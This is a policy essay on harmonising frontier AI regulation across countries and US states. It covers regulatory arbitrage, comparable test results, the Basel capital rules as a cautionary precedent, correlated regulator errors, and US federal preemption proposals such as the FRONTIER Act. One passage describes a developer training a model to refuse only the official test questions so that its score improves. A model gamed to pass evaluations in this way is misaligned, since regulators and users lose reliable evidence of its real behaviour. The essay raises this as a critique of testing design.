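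A country that hosts an AI developer could have a similar incentive. Suppose it has 1% of the world's people, and the developer's weak safeguards create an expected harm of $100 billion, spread evenly across the world's population. The country's share is $1 billion. If the developer would leave rather than accept stricter rules, and its presence is worth $5 billion to the country, the country is $4 billion better off keeping the rules weak, while the rest of the world bears $99 billion in expected harm.

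This is a good argument for strong rules where companies build frontier models, but it doesn't show that every country needs the same rules. A country without a frontier developer adds little danger by having no frontier law. Identical rules can also be weak. If every country adopted California's law, each developer could still decide for itself how much risk to accept.

### Moving to a lax jurisdiction

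If rules differ between countries, a developer might move its riskiest work to wherever the rules are weakest. Large banks are well placed to do this. Coffee quotes Gary Gensler, then head of a US derivatives regulator, as saying that the largest American banks each had 2,000 to 3,000 legal entities around the world. A company may also win weaker rules at home just by threatening to leave, which would not work if the rules were the same everywhere.

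But moving achieves little if a law applies to every model sold in a market. A developer that wants European customers has to comply with the AI Act wherever it trains its model. The GW Regulatory Studies Center compares this to the EU's privacy regulation, which many global companies chose to follow worldwide because running separate systems would have been harder.

That objection is persuasive for models on sale but weaker for models that a company uses only internally. A lab that kept its most capable model for its own research would have a reason to prefer a country whose law didn't cover internal use. But it would have to move staff or computing power, which is much slower than registering a subsidiary.

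If governments stop following common rules, companies can again gain an advantage by moving elsewhere. US authorities retreated from a plan to strengthen their version of the international bank rules, according to GlobalCapital's *Financial regulation at risk of fragmenting as US deviates from Basel*. Michael Hsu, then the acting head of a US banking regulator, thought that competition between regulators was becoming more likely as memories of the 2008 crisis faded.

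### Comparable incidents and test results

Suppose regulators in two countries test the same model on a set of hacking tasks, and it has a 20% chance of completing each task on any one attempt. One regulator allows a single attempt and reports a score of about 20%. The other allows ten and reports about 89%, if the attempts are independent. Anyone comparing the two reports would think the second described a far more dangerous model. A common testing procedure, or at least a common way of describing procedures, would prevent this mistake.

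Incident reports have a similar problem. To solve it, regulators would need to agree on what triggers a report as well as on a common form. The American state laws don't require a report of stolen weights until somebody is hurt, so a company there might never fill in the form.

They could do all this without imposing the same duties on developers. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, notes that securities regulators cooperate across borders under many agreements even though their countries' rules differ. She also cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. If a developer trains its model to refuse the 500 questions in an official test, the model's score will improve, but the model may still answer similar questions outside the test. Despite this danger, common reporting formats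 are the easiest part of convergence to defend, because a government that adopts them gives up very little.

### The Basel precedent

Bommasani and colleagues say that the science behind modern AI, including how to evaluate it, is immature, and warn that early policy choices can be hard to reverse. A common rule adopted now might therefore make a mistake hard to correct. Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that this happened with the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital.

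Capital is roughly the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, who bear losses before depositors do. Before the 2008 crisis, the Basel rules required banks to have capital equal to 8% of their assets, with each type of asset weighted by how risky regulators thought it was.

| $1,000 invested in | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| A loan to a company | 100% | $80 |
| A home mortgage | 50% | $40 |
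| Highly rated mortgage-backed securities | 20% | $16 |
| Government bonds | 0% | $0 |

A mortgage-backed security pays its owner from the repayments on many home loans. With the $40 of capital needed for one $1,000 mortgage, a bank could instead hold $2,500 of these securities. The low weight for mortgages was plausible in the 1980s, when lenders gave them mainly to people with good credit. By the mid-2000s, many of the loans behind the securities were to people with poor credit. Regulators had not raised the weights, and changing them internationally would have required many countries to agree. Banks around the world had bought similar securities, so when American borrowers began to default, the panic spread across borders.

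Romano's best evidence is that banks held more of these securities, on average, than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds, which did not have the same capital rules. This suggests that the rules influenced what banks bought. But banks may imitate each other anyway. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, also worry that large banks have become too similar, but according to *Appreciating diversity*, they think banks tend to become similar even without regulation, partly because a government is likely to rescue banks that fail together.

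Romano accepts that banks imitate each other, but thinks the risk weights steered them toward a particular asset. She also concedes that a simple limit on borrowing, without risk weights, would not have had that effect.

Coffee draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same crisis. He blames gaps between national rules, which let AIG take its risks offshore, and wants the United States and the EU to agree on common standards. Both could be right, because Romano describes a detailed common rule that was wrong, while Coffee describes a dangerous business that no rule covered.

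The precedent therefore matters more for some AI rules than for others. A duty to publish a safety framework does not push developers toward any particular safeguard, but a common test with a pass mark would be much more like a risk weight, because every developer would design its safeguards to pass it. The compute threshold falls between the two. If 10^26 operations turns out to be a poor indicator of danger, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea will all overlook the same dangerous models.

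### Three regulators and one hazard

Suppose three regulators examine a model that has a dangerous ability, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%. If they share one method and therefore make the same errors, the chance is 20%, which is 25 times higher.

The real figure probably lies between these two. Regulators read the same research, hire people with similar training and often depend on information from the same developer, so when one regulator misses a hazard, the others are more likely to miss it too. Suppose one hazard in ten is so unfamiliar that no current test would find it, and each regulator independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each regulator still misses 20% of hazards, and the chance that all three miss a given hazard is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 0.10. Using three methods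 instead of one therefore halves the risk, whereas fully independent methods would cut it by 96%. Regulators could get below 0.008 only by designing their tests to cover each other's gaps.

This protection comes from examining the model in different ways. If a developer runs one test and reports the result on three different forms, all three authorities will miss whatever the test missed, and the chance stays at 0.2. The American states are close to this situation now, because their laws rely mainly on developers' own assessments. Governments could standardize the forms and lose almost no protection, as long as they left outside testers free to use different methods. A common form might help, since a regulator that finds a hazard has to explain it to the others.

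Using several methods also produces more false alarms. If each regulator has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model to be dangerous, the chance of at least one false alarm is 10% with a shared method and 27% with three independent ones. If any one regulator could block a release, these false alarms would delay some safe models.

### Whether different laws work as experiments

Different laws might also help governments learn what works. Hung (2026) disputes that uniformity is inherently stabilizing and defends local experimentation. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy" at the panel Keith reported on. He opposed a proposed three-year block on state AI laws, arguing that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

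An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, objects that state laws are not really experiments. An experiment tests a hypothesis by collecting data and is ideally repeated, while a law tends to stay in force unless it has an expiry date.

Governments can run real experiments on regulation. Romano describes one that the US Securities and Exchange Commission began in 2004, which randomly varied a restriction on short selling (betting that a share's price will fall). Relaxing the restriction did not have the bad effects that company managers had predicted, so the commission changed the rule.

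With perhaps eight frontier AI developers and no catastrophe so far, nobody could run a similar trial to measure whether the Illinois audits prevent one. But states can learn simpler things from each other, such as whether enough qualified auditors exist and whether a company can produce a useful incident report in 72 hours.

### The pull toward the least demanding text

Governments negotiating a common text have to satisfy reluctant members, each with interests to protect. For example, the Basel definition of core capital includes some items that were prominent on the balance sheets of Japanese, American, French or German banks, and Romano finds little other justification for including them. The handbook chapter *Global Banking Regulation* describes the Basel Committee as highly effective while it issued loose guidelines, but points to signs that progress has stalled since the guidelines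 became detailed rules.

New York's RAISE Act partly fits this pattern, since it lost its ban on unreasonably risky models when the state adopted California's text. But stricter requirements can spread too. The FRONTIER Act includes New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and a yearly audit much like Illinois's.

One way to avoid a weak text is to begin with the strongest existing rules. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told the same panel as Fiefia that Congress should identify the best state protections and match them. Another way is to begin with fewer countries. Coffee recommends finding the smallest group that can solve a problem, having its members agree, and then bringing in other countries. He expects that waiting for every country to agree would produce a standard that is late, weak and easy to evade.

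His plan suited derivatives because the United States and the EU accounted for most of the trading. Even a small agreement on frontier AI is hard to reach, because the smallest useful group would probably have to include China, whose developers publish capable models that anyone can download.

### Rights, speech and wealth

Governments sometimes have good reasons to want different rules. The EU Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, but an American court might treat a duty to limit persuasive political writing as a restriction on free speech. China requires some AI services to uphold "core socialist values", a rule that neither Europeans nor Americans would accept.

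Countries also differ in how much money and expert staff they have for regulation. In *Mind the gap*, Beck, Jones and Knaack (2019) argue that international bank rules, written by a small group of regulators mostly from advanced economies, can be costly and risky for developing countries that adopt them unchanged. Many regulators there do so anyway, partly out of concern for their reputation. A government that copied a frontier AI law for similar reasons might commit its few experts to supervising frontier developers even though the country has none.

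Supporters of convergence can answer much of this by limiting the common set to catastrophic harm. No society wants an engineered pandemic, whatever it thinks about political speech. Countries could still disagree about how much risk to accept in return for faster growth. Romano cites a study of 83 countries from 1960 to 2000, which found that among countries with weak institutions, those that had financial crises grew faster on average than those with stable finances. A government might reasonably accept that trade-off for its own people, but it is much harder to justify if most of the potential victims live in other countries.

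### Checking a rival

A common rule is worth less to a government that can't tell whether its rival obeys it. Suppose the United States and China both agreed that their companies would not use models above a certain level of capability, even internally. Neither government could easily check what the other's companies were running, so each would fear falling behind if it kept its promise and the other didn't.

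This is a serious objection to an agreement to stop or slow down, because breaking it could bring a large advantage and be easy to hide. It is less serious for duties that each government would want to impose anyway. For example, China does not benefit if a terrorist uses a Chinese model to make a nerve agent, or if a criminal steals the weights of an unreleased one.

Governments can also check some things without a rival's help. Anyone with enough computing power can test a model whose weights are public, and Britain's AI Security Institute has already tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Such tests can show whether a published model gives dangerous help with pathogens, but not whether its developer is privately using a more capable model.

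## Minimum standards, uniform standards and mutual recognition

Governments that agree on a list of duties still have to decide whether members may impose stricter ones. Under a minimum standard, members can add stricter duties but can't fall below the common rule. Under a maximum standard, they can't go beyond it. A uniform standard is both a minimum and a maximum. Under mutual recognition, each member keeps its own law but accepts compliance with another member's law as compliance with its own. Members can also keep separate laws that all cite the same technical standard.

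### One audit under four arrangements

Suppose Congress had made California's SB 53, which requires no outside audit, national law in 2025. A year later Illinois decides, as it really did, that large developers need an outside audit every year.

If the national rule is a floor, Illinois can still require the audit. A developer that does business there has to pay for it, and people in other states benefit too, because the company probably has one safety framework for the whole country. Companies tend to dislike floors because the strictest state then more or less sets the rule for everyone.

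If the national rule is uniform, Illinois can't require the audit. Its legislators can only ask Congress to amend the law or ask companies to hire auditors voluntarily. Companies have a single set of duties, but if Congress was wrong to leave out audits, no state can show this by requiring them.

Under mutual recognition, Illinois can pass its audit law but has to accept a Californian company's compliance with California's law instead. Most of the largest American developers have their headquarters in California or Washington State, so the Illinois audit would apply to almost nobody. Governments can avoid this by recognising only laws they consider equivalent to their own. But Illinois would then refuse to recognise California's law, because it doesn't require audits, and the company would again have two sets of duties.

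A technical standard would settle how to carry out an audit but not whether a company needs one. At the December panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, said lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures, and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. If Illinois required an audit to such a standard and other states accepted the report as evidence, a developer could pay for one audit and use it everywhere. However, a committee with many industry experts could weaken the audit by revising the standard, without a vote by any legislature.

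### Washington's attempts to stop state laws

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can set either a floor or a ceiling. The first big attempt to preempt state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill, which offered no federal rule in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025. That November, House Republican leaders considered using the annual defence bill instead, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). That effort also failed. President Trump declared in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as quoted in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026).

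Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". The order could not displace any state law by itself, as Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, pointed out within days, according to Broadband Breakfast. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Colorado rewrote its AI Act before any court had decided the Justice Department's case against it.

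In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that makes a related argument. Under the proposed statement, a law like Colorado's original act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

Political pressure has worked faster than litigation. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have applied to developers above the usual 10^26 threshold. Those with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety plan, plus a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband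 Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force, and the bill might have failed anyway, but the Republicans who control Utah's legislature had a reason to heed it.

In a legislative framework published on March 20, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), the White House wanted to preempt state laws on developers' liability and avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency. EPIC called the framework "light on protection". The White House was requesting a uniform rule but had not yet specified most of its content.

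### The June draft

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act. For three years, it would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model but left them free to regulate use and deployment. Trahan's office said in a document that the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The draft would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data.

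In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the two sponsors praised the states' work but argued that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines". That is a good reason for a federal law but a weaker one for a ceiling on state requirements, because a state that adds an audit doesn't make anyone in another state less safe.

A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, wrote to Congress on June 16 to oppose the freeze, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They predicted that the industry would "weaponize" the clause in court. For example, suppose a state forbids chatbots from claiming to be real people when talking to children. The rule concerns a product already in use, but if a company can comply only by retraining its model, its lawyers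 could argue that the state is regulating development.

Some supporters of a federal law also objected. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors narrowed the June version's preemption clause over the next seven weeks. Section 9(b) of the July text covers only three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and verification, and incident reporting. On those subjects, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. The clause has no end date.

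The text does not define "new". If it means duties that a state adopts after the federal law passes, SB 53 survives. If it means duties that go beyond the federal ones, California could enforce only the parts of SB 53 that Congress had copied. On the first reading, it is unclear whether Illinois's audit law would survive, because the state passed it in 2026 but the duty starts in 2028. The July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause is "aimed at" the California, New York and Illinois statutes, so the sponsors evidently meant to displace existing laws too. A court might follow the summary, but it would start with the words of the act.

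The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal requirements. Large developers would not need a federal framework or an audit until a year after enactment, but nothing in section 9 delays the preemption. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, California might lose the power to enforce its framework duty that day, while the federal duty would not start until March 1, 2028. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

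Under the bill, states could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on unfair competition and nuisance law, could presumably continue. They could also regulate companies that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. Utah could therefore probably require Fiefia's child protection plan but not his general safety plan.

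States could also help enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue for federal penalties. The U.S. House of Representatives text gives the Justice Department priority, at least on the rules about licensed verifiers. If the department has already sued, a state can't sue over the same violation, and if the department sues later, the state's case has to wait.

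### A floor after the elections

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal law would remain in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, according to Lau and colleagues.

The table shows how each federal proposal would treat a state law that requires yearly audits of frontier developers.

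| Proposal | Form | Effect on the state's audit law |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium removed in July 2025 | Ban on state AI laws, with no federal rule | Blocked for ten years |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some federal money | Stands unless a court strikes it down |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Uniform national standard | Depends on what Congress writes |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Uniform rule on model development for three years | Probably blocked |
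| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Ceiling on three subjects, with no end date | Blocked if the duty is "new" |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Floor | Stands if it is "more protective" |

CCIA would lose the most from the last change. Schruers says preemption is not a goal for its own sake and that the question is whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not". A minimum standard does not guarantee a harmonized approach, because any state could still add to it. He also argues that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. That is plausible for AI rules in general but not for frontier laws, whose main duties apply only to very large developers.

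Butler thinks a federal law that matched the strongest state protections could serve as a common standard, and that courts could settle direct conflicts between it and state law in the ordinary way.

Fiefia wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and to leave subjects such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. That is close to the division in section 9. But he also plans to reintroduce his own frontier bill as a state senator, so he doesn't seem to think Utah should wait for federal action.

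The election made a federal ceiling less likely, but a federal floor would still not be easy to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would be up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate. Neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers expected only some movement. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will be in the new House. According to Crowell & Moring, his agenda includes federal safety requirements and independently verified standards.

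### Who decides what is more protective

Trahan's floor is difficult to apply when a state law is structured differently from the federal one, because it is hard to tell whether the state law is more protective. A 72-hour reporting deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one if the two laws are otherwise the same, but they rarely are.

Illinois and the July text of the FRONTIER Act both require yearly audits. In the earlier example, Illinois would require audits of the software company but not the growing lab, because its threshold depends only on revenue. The federal bill also counts AI spending, so it would require audits of the lab but not the software company. Each is therefore more protective than the other in one of the two cases.

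If a judge compared the two laws as a whole, the Illinois law might lose, because the federal bill also requires the very largest developers to undergo an adequacy assessment. The software company would then have no audit. If the judge compared the duties of each company separately, the Illinois audit would survive for the software company and the lab would still have its federal one. The second method seems better suited to a floor. Federal health privacy rules similarly keep state provisions that are "more stringent" and list the criteria for that label.

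Such a list would not settle every case, because a stricter duty can make people less safe. Suppose a state required developers to publish their frameworks without redactions. Researchers could check more of a company's claims, but criminals could also read how its filters work. People who agree on the facts could disagree about whether that law protects the public more than the federal one.

Congress also has to choose who makes the comparison:

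- Courts would be independent, but a ruling could take years, and companies would have a reason to sue over every new state law.
- The Commerce Department could decide faster, but it belongs to an administration that has spent a year trying to stop state AI laws.
- A state would nearly always conclude that its own law was protective enough.
- Congress could name the surviving laws in the statute, but a list written in 2027 would omit anything a state passed in 2028.

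Without the full text of Trahan's revision, nobody can tell which of these she would choose.

Butler relies on ordinary conflict preemption, which would avoid most of the problem. Under that doctrine, a state law gives way if a company can't obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. Nobody has to decide which law protects people more. A weaker state law could remain in force without doing much harm, because a company that reports an incident within 72 hours has also met a 15-day deadline. Companies could still argue about obstruction, for example if a state made them publish something that federal law let them redact, but a court would have a narrower question to answer.

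### Clauses that accept another government's rules

A minimum standard leaves companies with duplicated paperwork, but recognition clauses can remove some of it. The three state laws already have such clauses for incident reports. In California, Cal OES can designate a federal rule that it considers good enough, and a developer can then declare that it will follow that rule instead of the state's reporting requirement. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53, so California can still punish it.

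The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule, which is stricter than California's on both deadlines and stolen weights, would be a reasonable candidate for a substitute. A minimum standard does not settle who judges whether a substitute is good enough. For this one duty, the clause gives that decision to the state whose rule the company wants to replace.

Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it came with equivalent audits, so it is in effect using recognition to bargain for a stricter federal law. If Congress passed the July text of the FRONTIER Act, its preemption clause would probably make all three provisions unnecessary. If federal law set only minimum standards, the provisions would be useful and would answer part of CCIA's objection to a patchwork.

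However, the clauses cover only incident reports, not safety frameworks or model reports, and they recognize only federal rules. A developer that has reported an incident to New York within 72 hours still has to report it to California. The three states could recognize each other's rules without waiting for Congress, and this would be unusually easy because their definitions are almost identical.

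The EU has no equivalent clause for frontier models. The AI Act lets the EU make agreements under which foreign bodies can check high-risk systems, but that part of the act does not apply to general-purpose models. A provider that has not signed the Code of Practice can send the AI Office the framework it published for California. But the AI Office would still judge it by European requirements, so the provider might have to add a section on election manipulation.
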